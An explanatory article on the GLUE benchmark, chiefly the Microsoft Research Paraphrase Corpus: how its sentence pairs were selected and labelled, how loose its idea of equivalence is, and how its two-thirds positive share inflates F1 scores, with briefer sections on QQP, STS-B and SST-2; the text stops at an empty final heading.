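# The GLUE benchmark and the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus as tests of semantic equivalence in language models

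## What GLUE is and what its sentiment and paraphrase tasks ask

The General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE) is a benchmark, a fixed set of exercises with known answers, for comparing language models and other systems that process English text. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled it from nine tasks, and it became a standard test for new language models. In each task, a system takes one or two sentences as input and outputs a label or a number. In one task, the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC), the input is two sentences from news reports, and the label indicates whether they mean the same thing.

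Researchers still use GLUE. *ElaLoRA* (2025) uses it to compare ways of adapting a model to new tasks, and *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) rebuilds its tasks, including MRPC, for Turkish.

### Why nine tasks

Before GLUE, researchers mostly built each language system for a single job, such as answering questions or judging sentiment. Wang and colleagues observed that these systems performed poorly on text from outside their training data. They worried that a system could do well on one dataset by learning surface patterns specific to it.

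Wang and colleagues' remedy was to score the same method on many tasks, with different kinds of text and very different amounts of training data. MRPC has about 3,700 training pairs, while GLUE's other paraphrase task has 364,000. When a task has few examples, a system has to use knowledge of English learned elsewhere, and the benchmark was meant to reward this transfer. They built the main tasks from existing datasets that researchers already considered hard and interesting, so GLUE also inherited the quirks of each dataset.

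| Task | What the system must decide | Training items | Test items | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this a grammatical English sentence? | 8,500 | 1,000 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | Is this film-review text positive or negative? | 67,000 | 1,800 | Accuracy |
| MRPC | Do these two news sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | 1,700 | Accuracy and F1 |
| QQP | Do these two questions ask the same thing? | 364,000 | 391,000 | Accuracy and F1 |
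| STS-B | How similar in meaning are these two sentences? | 5,700 | 1,400 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
| MNLI | Does the first sentence entail the second, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | 20,000 | Accuracy on two test sets |
| QNLI | Does this sentence contain the answer to this question? | 105,000 | 5,400 | Accuracy |
| RTE | Does the first text entail the second? | 2,500 | 3,000 | Accuracy |
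| WNLI | Does a sentence entail a copy of itself with a noun in place of the pronoun? | 634 | 146 | Accuracy |

Accuracy is the share of items on which the system's label matches the human one. F1 combines precision and recall, and GLUE adds it for the two tasks whose labels are unevenly distributed. Matthews correlation also suits uneven labels. It runs from -1 to 1, and uninformed guessing scores 0.

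### From training to a leaderboard score

Most developers prepare a system for GLUE by fine-tuning a pretrained model, a neural network that has already learned from a large body of text, typically by predicting missing or upcoming words. Fine-tuning means training the model further on the labelled examples of one task. For MRPC, the model takes in both sentences of a pair and outputs a probability for each of the two labels. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the human label and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that label more probable. A few passes through the 3,700 pairs are usually enough.

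GLUE's rules let entrants train a separate copy of a model for each task, so a high overall score does not mean that any single network can do all nine. In Wang and colleagues' tests, however, the best system trained jointly on all the tasks averaged 70.0, compared with 66.5 for the best set of systems trained separately for each task.

Each dataset has a training set, from which the system learns; a development set (also called the validation set), which developers use to choose between designs and settings, such as how long to train; and a test set for the final measurement. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017), the source of GLUE's similarity task, advises researchers to use the test set sparingly, and only once the design and settings are final. Otherwise developers begin to make choices that fit the test items, and the score no longer indicates how well the system would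 do on new text.

GLUE enforces this by withholding the test labels. A developer runs the system on the unlabelled test items, uploads the answers to the GLUE website and gets a score for each task. The site limits each user to two submissions a day. For four of the tasks (CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI), the test labels had never been public. MRPC, SST-2 and STS-B are older public datasets, so GLUE can withhold only its own copy of the labels.

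Many published GLUE figures come from the development sets rather than the test sets. *EmbBERT* (2025), for example, reports development-set results because the test labels are unavailable, and cites earlier work that did the same. MRPC's development set has 408 pairs, so each pair accounts for about a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy. If the developers also used those pairs to choose their settings, the figure will tend to overstate the system's performance.

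The overall score is the plain average of the nine task scores, and a task with two measures contributes the average of the two. Wang and colleagues' strongest baseline had an accuracy of 78.0 and an F1 of 84.4 on MRPC, so MRPC contributed 81.2. On QQP it scored 84.3 and 63.1, which contributed 73.7. Averaging these with the other seven task scores gives the 70.0 above. QQP's test set is about 230 times as large as MRPC's, but each task counts for one ninth of the overall score, so a single MRPC pair counts about 230 times as much as a single QQP question pair.

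### Entailment and semantic equivalence

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The dog is asleep on the sofa" entails "The dog is asleep", but not the reverse, since the dog might be asleep in the garden. Two sentences are semantically equivalent, in the strict sense, when each entails the other. "The dog is asleep on the sofa" and "On the sofa, the dog is asleep" are equivalent, but they would not be if one contained a fact that the other lacked.

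Shared wording is a poor guide to whether two sentences mean the same thing. GLUE's separate diagnostic set includes the sentences "I have never seen a hummingbird" and "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying". The first entails the second but not the reverse, because someone who has only seen hummingbirds in flight could truthfully say only the second.

### Two yes-or-no tasks: MRPC and QQP

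MRPC comes closest to testing equivalence directly. Wang and colleagues describe its labels as human judgements of whether the sentences in a pair "are semantically equivalent". Theron (2023) points out in *Contextualizing the Limits of Model & Evaluation Dataset Curation* that the working standard was looser than mutual entailment, because a strict reading would have left little except near-identical strings.

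Theron reprints one pair labeled as a paraphrase and one labeled as not a paraphrase. In the positive pair, one sentence reports that a General Jeffery would "donate his military pension to charity" for his period in office at Yarralumla, the residence of Australia's governor-general. The other says he would give it away "while he served" there. The wording differs, but the facts are the same. In the negative pair, both sentences report that the European Union banned imports of genetically modified food in 1998. One adds that the United States wants the ban lifted, and the other that consumers had feared for their health. The sentences share the central fact, but neither entails the other.

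Quora Question Pairs (QQP) grew out of an effort by Quora, a website where users post and answer questions, to have a single page for each distinct question so that answers would not scatter across duplicates. According to Thakur's *Is That a Duplicate Quora Question?*, the company released the data on 24 January 2017. Its announcement, which survives in Baselight's *First Quora Dataset Release*, gives an example of duplicate questions in which one asks for the "most populous state" in the country and the other asks which state more people live in than any other.

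A question is neither true nor false, so the definition of entailment does not apply directly. Two questions can instead be called equivalent when the same answer settles both. Quora's criterion was that the intent behind them is identical, which usually but not always gives the same result. *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset* (Sharma, Graesser and colleagues, 2019) lists some apparent labelling errors. In one pair labelled "not duplicate", the first question asks whether there is any difference between Pepsi and Coca-Cola, and the second asks what the difference is. The label is defensible if the first question is read literally, as calling for a yes or a no, but mistaken if the pair is judged by what the person wants to know. The same label is harder to defend on any reading for "What bird is this?" and "What is this bird?".

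It is unclear how common such cases are. Theron could find no detailed account of how Quora labelled the pairs, and suspects a mixture of human and automated decisions. He cites a blind check in which an independent reviewer agreed with Quora's label on 83.5% of 200 pairs. This is a rough estimate, based on one reviewer and a small sample, and it doesn't show who was right when the two disagreed. Still, a system that scores 90% on QQP agrees with Quora's labels more often than that reviewer did, and may have partly learned Quora's labelling habits.

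The balance of labels also reflects how Quora collected the data. Its first sample contained far more duplicates than non-duplicates, so Quora added non-duplicate pairs, some of them "related questions" on similar topics. Of the 404,290 labelled pairs that Sharma and colleagues examined, 63% are not duplicates. Quora warned that the questions do not represent what people ask on the site, and Wang and colleagues noted that the balance of labels differs between the training and test sets.

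### Degrees of similarity: STS-B

The Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark (STS-B) replaces the yes-or-no question with a scale. Cer and colleagues selected 8,628 English sentence pairs from annual competitions held between 2012 and 2017. About half come from news, and the rest from image and video captions and online forums. Human raters scored each pair from 0 to 5, though the GLUE paper gives the range as 1 to 5, and later work such as *SqueezeBERT* (2020) repeats this. Five crowd workers rated each pair added in 2017, and the average became the reference score.

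Each grade has a verbal definition. A 5 means that the sentences are completely equivalent, as in "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin". A 4 means that only unimportant details differ, such as whether two boys playing video games are on a couch. A 3 means that the sentences are "roughly equivalent", but some important information differs or is missing. A 1 means that they share a topic but little else. A 0 means that they are completely dissimilar, as when one describes a black dog in the snow and the other a racing driver in the mud.

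GLUE evaluates this task using the Pearson and Spearman correlations between the system's scores and the human scores. Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and Spearman correlation compares only how the two sets of scores rank the pairs.

Only the top of the STS-B scale corresponds to equivalence, and scores in the middle can be misleading. In one pair that Cer and colleagues found difficult for the competing systems, one caption describes a girl in water with goggles and a swimming cap, and the other describes a girl without them. If both describe the same girl, they contradict each other, yet the human score was 3.0, above the midpoint of the scale, because so much else matches. Anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer from STS-B has to choose a cut-off, which determines how similar a pair must be to count as a "yes". Theron counted every pair scoring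 3 or more as similar, which by the scale's own wording includes pairs that differ in important information.

STS-B also overlaps with MRPC. It contains 1,500 news pairs from MSRpar, a file that the organisers of a 2012 competition drew from MRPC. Strong results on the two tasks are therefore not fully independent evidence.

### The polarity of a single text: SST-2

In SST-2, the system labels a single excerpt from a film review as positive or negative, so the task does not directly test whether two sentences mean the same thing. "A smile on your face" and "spiffy animated feature" are both labeled positive, though their meanings differ. Equivalent sentences should receive the same label, but a shared label is almost no evidence that two sentences are equivalent.

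The data come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. They took an older collection of 10,662 review excerpts from the website Rotten Tomatoes and ran it through a parser, a program that breaks a sentence into its grammatical parts. The parser split some excerpts in two, leaving 11,855 sentences, and divided these into 215,154 distinct nested phrases. Three crowd workers rated each phrase on a slider with 25 positions that started at neutral. The phrases appeared in random order so that the surrounding text would not influence the ratings.

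Most workers left the slider at one of five marked points, so the researchers sorted the results into five classes from very negative to very positive. The two-way version merges the two classes on each side and discards the neutral sentences. On a scale from 0 to 1, sentences below 0.4 count as negative and those above 0.6 as positive, according to *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (2017). This removes about a fifth of the sentences, including many that a reader might hesitate to label, and leaves 6,920 for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing.

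GLUE's training set, however, has 67,349 items in the copy hosted by Hugging Face, a company that distributes datasets and models. That is roughly ten times the number of sentences available. Many of the first hundred items are fragments, such as "of saucy" (positive), "heroes" (positive) and "many pointless" (negative), although Wang and colleagues write that they "use only sentence-level labels". The development and test sets have 872 and 1,821 items, the same numbers as in the sentence-only version. GLUE thus trains on phrases and sentences together and evaluates on whole sentences. *Cell-aware Stacked LSTMs for Modeling Sentences* (2018) describes this older convention.

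The phrase labels were central to the original project because Socher and colleagues wanted to test composition, which is how a phrase's meaning arises from its words and the way they combine. Methods that only counted words had stalled at around 80% accuracy on single sentences, and they have trouble with negation. Changing "most compelling" to "least compelling" reverses the judgment, while "not terrible" is milder than "terrible" but still isn't praise. With a label on every phrase, a model could learn where in a sentence the sentiment changes.

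The dataset designers' own results suggest that ordinary test accuracy captures little of the ability they cared about. On whole sentences, their new neural network reached 85.4% accuracy, and a simple statistical method based on counts of adjacent word pairs reached 83.1%. They then negated 21 positive sentences. The network correctly reversed its classification on 15 of them (71.4%), and the counting method on 4 (19.0%). The sample is very small, but the gap is large. Standard test accuracy presumably misses this difference because most review sentences contain enough plainly positive or negative words to reveal their sentiment.

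Training on phrases appears to help with composition. *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification* (2019) compares two versions of BERT, a pretrained model from Google. The version fine-tuned on phrases scored 55.1% on the five-class task, against 53.0% for the version fine-tuned on sentences alone. On a separate collection of difficult sentences, it did much better with negation and somewhat worse with irony.

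## How the paraphrase corpus was built and what its labels mean

MRPC grew out of a shortage of paraphrase data. In the early 2000s, several research groups treated paraphrase as a kind of translation from English into English, and the translation systems of the time learned from large collections of sentences paired with their translations. No comparable collection existed for paraphrase, because people rarely write the same text twice in different words. News comes closest, since a single event can produce hundreds of articles in a short time, some written independently and others lightly edited from one agency's story. In *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*, Microsoft researchers Dolan and Brockett (2005) explain how they drew 5,801 labelled sentence pairs from this material.

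### From news clusters to sentence pairs

They started with two years of news articles from the web, which software had grouped into 32,408 clusters of related stories. The clusters contained about 9.5 million sentences. Most pairs of sentences from the same cluster have little to do with each other, so the researchers kept a pair only if it met one of two conditions:

- The sentences were similar as strings. At most 20 word edits turned one into the other, and the shorter was more than 66% as long as the longer.
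- Both sentences came from the first three of their articles, and the shorter was more than half as long as the longer.

The second condition relies on the fact that journalists tend to sum up a story in its opening lines. Two articles on the same event should therefore open with much the same facts, even if they share few words. Dolan, Quirk and Brockett (2004) had tried this in *Unsupervised Construction of Large Paraphrase Corpora*. The method correctly matched two reports of a virus built from synthetic genes, one giving the time as 14 days and the other as two weeks. It also matched a sentence about a man who should have spent the day performing brain surgery with one about a surgeon suspended after "a dispute over a bowl of soup".

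The two conditions produced 13,127,938 pairs. Dolan and Brockett then kept only sentences from 61,618 articles whose authors and copyright holders they could identify, and applied stricter filters. Each sentence had to be 5 to 40 words long. The two sentences in a pair had to share at least three words, and the shorter had to be at least two thirds as long as the longer. They also had to differ by at least eight word insertions or deletions, a rule meant to remove pairs that differed only by a typo, a British spelling or a small editorial change. These steps left 49,375 candidate pairs, less than 0.4% of the original number.

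| Stage | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Similar or opening sentences from the same news cluster | 13,127,938 |
| Known author, and within the limits on length and overlap | 49,375 |
| Accepted by the classifier | 20,574 |
| Drawn at random for human rating | 5,801 |
| Judged equivalent | 3,900 |

The classifier was a support vector machine, a program that learns from labelled examples where to draw the boundary between two classes. It was trained on a separate set of 10,000 pairs that two annotators had labelled. Many of its inputs were surface features of the text: the lengths of the sentences, the number of words they shared and the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. It also used lists of related word forms and synonyms.

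Dolan and Brockett wanted the corpus to include negative examples that looked plausible, which they called "near-miss" pairs, so they set the classifier to accept pairs too readily. It accepted 20,574 of the 49,375 candidates, or 42%, and the researchers drew 5,801 of these at random for human raters. The classifier had therefore accepted every negative pair in MRPC as a likely paraphrase.

### What the filters left out

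Requiring three shared words removes some of the paraphrases that are hardest to recognise. Dolan, Quirk and Brockett give an example of a pair that an earlier version of this filter discarded. In one sentence, astronomers say there was no chance that an object "would endanger our planet". In the other, NASA emphasises that "there was never danger of a collision". Most readers would accept that both report the same statement, but they share only the words "there" and "was".

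Dolan and Brockett acknowledged the problem and wrote that the excluded pairs were in many ways "the most interesting of all". They also cited other researchers' measurement of average word overlap in the corpus as 0.7, which they considered high. MRPC therefore cannot show whether a system can recognise a paraphrase that shares almost no words with the original. It also has few easy negatives, because the classifier had already rejected most pairs that looked unrelated.

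The effect of the authorship rule is harder to judge. The rule removed most of the available articles, and the researchers took at most one sentence from each remaining article. They wrote that the consequences were "not yet known".

### How the raters decided

An outside company, the Butler Hill Group, supplied three raters. Two of them judged each pair independently, and the third decided when the first two disagreed. The raters had to decide whether the two sentences could be considered "semantically equivalent", and were instructed to use their best judgement about whether the sentences meant the same thing "at a high level". They accepted 3,900 pairs, or 67%, and rejected 1,901.

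Before the raters labelled the sentence pairs, Dolan and Brockett replaced several kinds of detail, including days, dates, numbers and sums of money, with generic tags. A rater saw a tag for "day" where the article had "Tuesday", and a tag for "money" where it had "$10,000". The published corpus restores the original words, so a language model can detect conflicts between figures that were hidden from the raters.

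The two judges agreed on 84% of pairs on average. Some of that agreement would have occurred by luck, because two people who both say "yes" most of the time will often coincide even if neither reads the sentences. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

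If each judge said "yes" to 67% of pairs at random, both would say "yes" to 0.67 × 0.67 = 0.449 of the pairs and "no" to 0.33 × 0.33 = 0.109, so they would agree by chance on 0.558. The observed agreement of 0.84 then gives a kappa of (0.84 − 0.558) / (1 − 0.558), or about 0.64. Dolan and Brockett report 0.62 (printed as "62"), which is what the formula gives if the judges said "yes" to about 70% of pairs. With evenly divided labels, the same agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

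Dolan and Brockett called this level of agreement good, but low enough to show that the task was difficult. If the judges disagreed on 16% of all 5,801 pairs, the third rater settled about 930 of them by a two-to-one vote. The corpus contains only the final labels, so its users cannot tell these pairs from the unanimous ones. Dolan and Brockett planned to publish more about the individual judgements in later releases.

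### Stricter instructions made agreement worse

Dolan and Brockett tried several times to make the raters' task more concrete, and agreement between raters fell each time. In one trial they added a checkbox for recording that one sentence fully entailed the other, which frustrated the raters and slowed them down. In another they tried to list the grammatical changes that should not count against a pair, and in most cases agreement collapsed. After the raters had judged hundreds of pairs, the researchers asked them which instructions would help, and got few useful suggestions. They concluded that each pair was so idiosyncratic that common sense had to take precedence over formal guidelines.

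A few firm rules did help. The main one covered expressions that refer back to something earlier in an article, such as "he" or "the company". Raters had to treat such an expression as equivalent to the full name or description, however much the two differed in length or wording. One of the paper's examples pairs a sentence in which Colin Powell, then US secretary of state, "brushed off this possibility" with one in which he "ruled out a non-aggression treaty". The first sentence doesn't identify the possibility on its own. The rule makes sense if you know that both sentences come from reports of the same event. A system given only the two sentences has to assume this, and in this corpus the assumption is usually correct.

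### Mostly equivalent

Dolan and Brockett acknowledged that most of the pairs labelled "equivalent" fall short of strict equivalence, which they called "bidirectional entailment". They wrote that these pairs show only "mostly bidirectional entailments", because one sentence contains something that the other lacks or puts differently.

One such pair concerns a succession at the top of a company. The first sentence reads "Charles O. Prince, 53, was named as Mr. Weill's successor." The second reports the same appointment and adds that Prince was Weill's "longtime confidant". The second entails the first, but nobody could learn of the long friendship from the first. Both judges accepted the pair. (It also suggests that the minimum-difference filter did not work exactly as the paper describes, since the two sentences differ by only three distinct words.)

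The standard could stretch a good deal further. Dolan and Brockett list four sentences about sudden oak death, a tree disease, and state that any two of them would have qualified as paraphrases:

- US scientists have sequenced the genome of the fungus that causes the disease.
- Researchers announced on Thursday that they had completed the genetic blueprint of the culprit.
- Scientists have worked out the genetic code of a pathogen that has killed tens of thousands of native oaks in California.
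- The Joint Genome Institute, based in the East Bay, said on Thursday that it had unravelled the blueprint.

Only the third sentence gives the scale of the damage, and only the fourth gives the day and the institute. Both report the same news, that someone has decoded this organism's genome.

Dolan and Brockett relaxed the standard because, as Theron noted, a strict one would have left little but near-identical strings. In one such pair, two reports of a record high for the euro use "highest price" and "highest level". Such pairs are common in news because editors make small changes to agency copy. A system can learn synonyms from them, but Dolan and Brockett wanted the larger rewordings that make paraphrase difficult, and in real news those nearly always differ somewhat in content. They found some complete rewordings, such as a report that the casino owner Steve Wynn paid $23.5 million for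 a Renoir and another that describes him "nabbing" it for that sum, but not enough to fill a corpus.

The raters still rejected pairs that differed too much. In one rejected pair, about a woman named Slough, one sentence gave her date of birth and her age at death, and the other called her the oldest living American at the time she died. The sentences overlap, but their main points differ. Individual raters largely decided for themselves how much difference was too much.

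Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), a different group from the creators of GLUE, later re-annotated MRPC for *ParaTag*, a dataset that marks every phrase in either sentence of a pair that has no counterpart in the other. Of 1,604 pairs labelled "paraphrase", 90% had at least one such phrase. In one pair, commercial use of a new version of the Linux kernel is months away "for most customers" in the first sentence, while the second mentions "major Linux distributors" instead. The test is severe because an unimportant phrase counts as much as an important one. By this measure, about one positive pair in ten is a paraphrase in the strict sense, which quantifies Dolan and Brockett's "mostly".

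In *Towards Better Characterization of Paraphrases*, Liu and Soh (2022) examined the names and quantities in the corpus. Of the 3,900 positive pairs, 3,016 (77%) had at least one name or quantity that did not match across the two sentences. Liu and Soh blamed the loose instructions and the tags, and published a revised corpus that relabels 2,064 of the positive pairs as negative. In their main example, the stock of PG&E, an energy company, rises $2.11 on a Friday to close at $21.51 in one sentence and rises $1.63 to $21.03 in the other. With the tags in place, a rater would have seen only that a stock had risen by some amount, by some percentage, to some price, on the same exchange.

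The sentences in the example contain different information but need not conflict. Both sets of figures imply a starting price of $19.40, so the sentences probably describe the same stock on the same day, once during trading and once at the close. An unmatched item may also be a harmless addition, such as a day of the week that only one sentence mentions. The 77% therefore measures how often the details differ, not the share of wrong labels.

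### What separates "yes" from "no"

If most positive pairs contain extra or different information, the negative pairs must differ from them in some other way, or only in degree. The most detailed evidence comes from Kovatchev, Martí and Salamó (2018), who annotated all 5,801 pairs for *ETPC*, the Extended Typology Paraphrase Corpus. Their scheme breaks the relation between two sentences into small, named changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym, turning an active verb into a passive one, or adding a phrase. It also separates changes that preserve the meaning from those that alter it.

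In the 1,901 negative pairs, expert linguists marked the specific differences responsible for the change in meaning, and a pair could have several. They found that:

- in 65.5% of the pairs, one sentence contained material that the other lacked;
- in 22.5%, a name, date or other specific reference had changed;
- in 15.5%, one word had replaced another that meant something different in that context;
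- in 4.4%, a word had given way to its opposite;
- in 13.7%, the sentences differed so much that the annotators could not single out a cause.

Extra material is therefore the most common reason for a "no" label, but it is also common in pairs labeled "yes". Additions and deletions make up 26% of the changes annotators recorded in the positive pairs. An earlier version of that annotation, listed by the Barcelona research group CLiC, contains 22,105 changes in the 3,900 pairs. If the total stayed roughly the same, each positive pair has about one and a half additions or deletions on average. The remaining changes were also distributed similarly in the two classes, although Kovatchev and colleagues had annotated the meaning-preserving changes in only 500 of the negative pairs when they published. A system learning from MRPC therefore largely has to learn how much extra information these raters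 would tolerate.

Their tolerance was not always consistent. In one negative pair, Microsoft's shares fell 5% to $27.45 before the market opened in one sentence and 4.7% to $27.54 in after-hours trading in the other, both from a close of $28.91. Much like the PG&E pair, these sentences measure one price movement at two moments, but they received the opposite label. The labels may differ because the Microsoft sentences name the two trading sessions in words, which the tags would not have hidden.

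The tags also affect how to read the *ETPC* figures. In one pair, the Canadian dollar was slipping on Friday in one sentence and rising on Thursday in the other. The linguists marked both differences as altering the meaning. The 2005 raters would have seen the same tag in place of each day, so only the change from falling to rising can have influenced them. They must have rejected some of the 22.5% of pairs with a changed name or date for other reasons. The annotation describes differences in the published text, which only partly explain why the raters rejected a pair.

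Changes of syntax and discourse make up less than 10% of the meaning-preserving changes in MRPC, and the annotators found at most a few among the changes that alter meaning. The corpus hardly contains pairs like "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", so a system could do well on it while taking little account of who did what to whom. Kovatchev and colleagues proposed using their annotation to report a system's results separately for each type of change. Wahle (2025) takes up the same idea in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, arguing that a single yes-or-no label hides which changes in a text preserve its meaning.

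### Why two thirds of the pairs are positive

Most pairs in both the training and test sets are labelled as paraphrases. According to the Association for Computational Linguistics' results page, *Paraphrase Identification (State of the art)*, 2,753 of the 4,076 training pairs (67.5%) and 1,147 of the 1,725 test pairs (66.5%) have this label. GLUE takes its development set from the original training set.

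Dolan and Brockett treated this proportion as an estimate of their method's precision, the share of pairs accepted by the classifier that human raters also accepted. They deliberately lowered it by making the classifier too lenient, and a different setting would have given the corpus a different balance. The proportion is therefore a poor guide to how often news sentences match.

Paraphrases were much less common in samples that no classifier had selected. When Dolan, Quirk and Brockett paired the opening sentences of related articles, two evaluators rated 118 of 448 pairs (26.3%) as full paraphrases and another 151 as partial ones. Of the 10,000 hand-labelled pairs used to train the classifier, 2,968 (29.7%) were positive.

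The two sets also had different labeling rules, so selection does not account for the whole gap between 30% and 67%. For the 10,000 pairs described in *Support Vector Machines for Paraphrase Identification and Corpus Construction* (Brockett and Dolan, 2005), annotators took a conservative view, under which a pair counted as negative if one sentence had a clause with no counterpart in the other. Pairs on which the two annotators disagreed also counted as negative, whereas in MRPC a third rater decided. MRPC's judges disagreed on 16% of pairs, so the same rule for disagreements would have left its positive share at 51% or more, which means that rule can explain only part of the gap. The stricter definition may have mattered more. Under it, the Prince pair would presumably have been negative, as would many others in which one sentence contains more information. Nobody appears to have rated one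 set of pairs under both sets of rules, so we can't tell how much of the 67% comes from the classifier and how much from the raters' leniency.

### Doubts about MRPC as training data

Dolan and Brockett expected people to use the corpus mainly for evaluation. They thought its small size and selection biases might make it unsuitable for direct use in training.

Brockett and Dolan tested this by training one classifier on the 10,000 hand-labelled pairs and another on MRPC's 4,076 training pairs, then using each to pick out likely paraphrases from a larger pool of news sentences. The first classifier selected 24,588 pairs and the second selected 49,914. They used each collection to train a program that learns which words in one sentence correspond to which words in the other, and checked its output against human annotations. For words that were not identical, the error rate was 24.7% with the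 first collection and 28.3% with the second, compared with 33.8% for the unfiltered pool. The classifier trained on MRPC therefore reduced errors, but by less than the one trained on the hand-labelled set from which MRPC had been derived.

They offered several explanations. MRPC is smaller, and because an earlier classifier had selected its pairs, a new classifier trained on them picks up the old one's biases. They also pointed to the balance of labels, writing that MRPC has a higher proportion of negative examples than real data. This must be a slip for "positive", since their remedy is to add more negatives. A classifier trained on twice as many positives as negatives can be expected to accept too many pairs, which fits the larger collection it produced.

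GLUE uses MRPC for both training and testing. The training and test pairs went through the same filters, classifier and raters, so a model that learns the patterns this process produced will benefit from them on the test. It will be less accurate on sentences that were selected in another way.

The Turkish version of MRPC in *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* shows how much the balance can shift when the procedure changes. Altinok built it from about 745,000 Turkish news articles and copied the English filters almost exactly: 5 to 40 words, a length ratio of two thirds, three shared words and a difference of at least eight edits. Altinok counted shared words and edits on dictionary forms because Turkish uses word endings for much of what English expresses with separate words. About 40,000 candidate pairs remained. A classifier trained on a translation of MRPC labelled the clearest cases,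 and human annotators focused on about 1,500 pairs where the classifier and a large language model gave different labels or both had low confidence.

The resulting corpus has about 1,600 paraphrases and 3,500 non-paraphrases, so about 31% of its pairs are positive. This is close to the reverse of MRPC's distribution, though Altinok calls the two similar.

The labelling rules probably contributed to the difference. As in the English corpus, two sentences can count as paraphrases when they make the same main claim and one adds a detail that does not contradict the other. But the Turkish annotators saw the actual figures and had to answer "no" if these conflicted, so a report that a ministry had appointed 500 teachers does not match one that it had appointed 600. Differences in certainty also counted, so an alleged bankruptcy does not match a confirmed one. When in doubt, annotators had to choose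 "no". The choice of articles may matter too, because Altinok restricted pairs to articles from the same outlet and, where possible, the same author, which would exclude most cases of two newspapers reporting one event.

A system that labelled every pair a paraphrase would be right on 66.5% of the English test pairs but only about 31% of the Turkish pairs.

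## Class imbalance and the F1 score

Accuracy counts every correct answer equally, so a system can score respectably by favouring the more common label. For MRPC and QQP, GLUE also reports F1, which guards well against this when the positive class is rare. In MRPC, however, two thirds of the pairs are positive ("equivalent"), so a system that labels every pair equivalent gets an F1 well above its accuracy.

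### Four kinds of answer

A confusion matrix sorts a system's answers on a yes-or-no task into four groups, according to the system's answer and the human label.

| | System says "equivalent" | System says "not equivalent" |
|---|---|---|
| Human label: equivalent | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Human label: not equivalent | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of the system's "yes" answers that are right. Recall is TP / (TP + FN), the share of the equivalent pairs that the system finds. A system can usually trade one for the other. If it outputs "yes" only at very high confidence, its precision will be high, but it will miss many paraphrases.

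F1 combines the two in a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower value. With a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.55, but F1 is only 0.18. The formula simplifies to one that uses the counts directly:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 does not count true negatives, so a system gets no credit for correctly rejecting a non-equivalent pair, although wrongly accepting one lowers its score.

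### Answering "yes" to everything

MRPC's test set has 1,725 pairs, of which 1,147 are equivalent and 578 are not. An always-yes baseline labels every pair equivalent, so it has 1,147 true positives, 578 false positives and nothing in the other two cells. Its scores are:

- accuracy = 1,147 / 1,725 = 66.5%
- precision = 66.5% and recall = 100%
- F1 = (2 × 1,147) / (2 × 1,147 + 578) = 79.9%

If a share p of the pairs is positive, a classifier that labels every pair positive has an F1 of 2p / (1 + p). This rises towards 1 as positives become more common.

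All 17 baselines in Wang and colleagues' 2018 results table for GLUE have a higher accuracy on MRPC than always answering yes, but three have a lower F1. The simplest baseline was a BiLSTM, a neural network that reads each sentence word by word in both directions. Trained on MRPC alone, it had an accuracy of 69.3%, which is 2.8 points above always answering yes, and an F1 of 79.4%, which is half a point below. The table doesn't include always answering yes for MRPC, although the paper makes the equivalent comparison for WNLI, where no model beat always predicting the most frequent label.

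A system that labels every MRPC pair a paraphrase would score 73.2 on GLUE's average of accuracy and F1, compared with 74.4 for the BiLSTM and 81.2 for the strongest overall baseline. Most of an MRPC score in the seventies is therefore no evidence that a system can compare two sentences.

### Equal errors, unequal F1

Suppose two systems each make 345 errors on the MRPC test set. System A says "yes" readily, while system B is more selective.

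| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 1,090 | 920 |
| False negatives | 57 | 227 |
| False positives | 288 | 118 |
| True negatives | 290 | 460 |
| Accuracy | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Precision | 0.791 | 0.886 |
| Recall | 0.950 | 0.802 |
| F1 | 0.863 | 0.842 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.73 | 0.80 |

System A has the higher F1, even though it accepts half of the non-equivalent pairs and System B correctly rejects 80% of them. When two systems make the same number of errors (FP + FN), F1 depends only on the number of true positives, so the system that finds more of the equivalent pairs scores higher.

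Matthews correlation, which GLUE uses for its grammar task, takes all four cells into account:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the human labels and the system's labels, with "yes" written as 1 and "no" as 0. For a system that always answers "yes", the formula gives zero divided by zero. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, resolve this by replacing the zeros in the empty cells of the confusion matrix with a tiny number. As that number shrinks, the MCC tends to 0, which is also the average for coin-tossing.

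Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of equivalent pairs that the system accepts and the share of non-equivalent pairs that it rejects. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) calls it macro recall and interprets it as an estimate of the chance that the system correctly labels an item drawn at random from a randomly chosen class. Always answering yes scores 0.5, as does any other way of answering without reading the sentences.

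F1 also depends on which label counts as positive. If "not equivalent" were the positive class, the same answers would give A an F1 of 0.627 and B an F1 of 0.727. Accuracy, Matthews correlation and balanced accuracy would stay the same.

### The same pattern in published results

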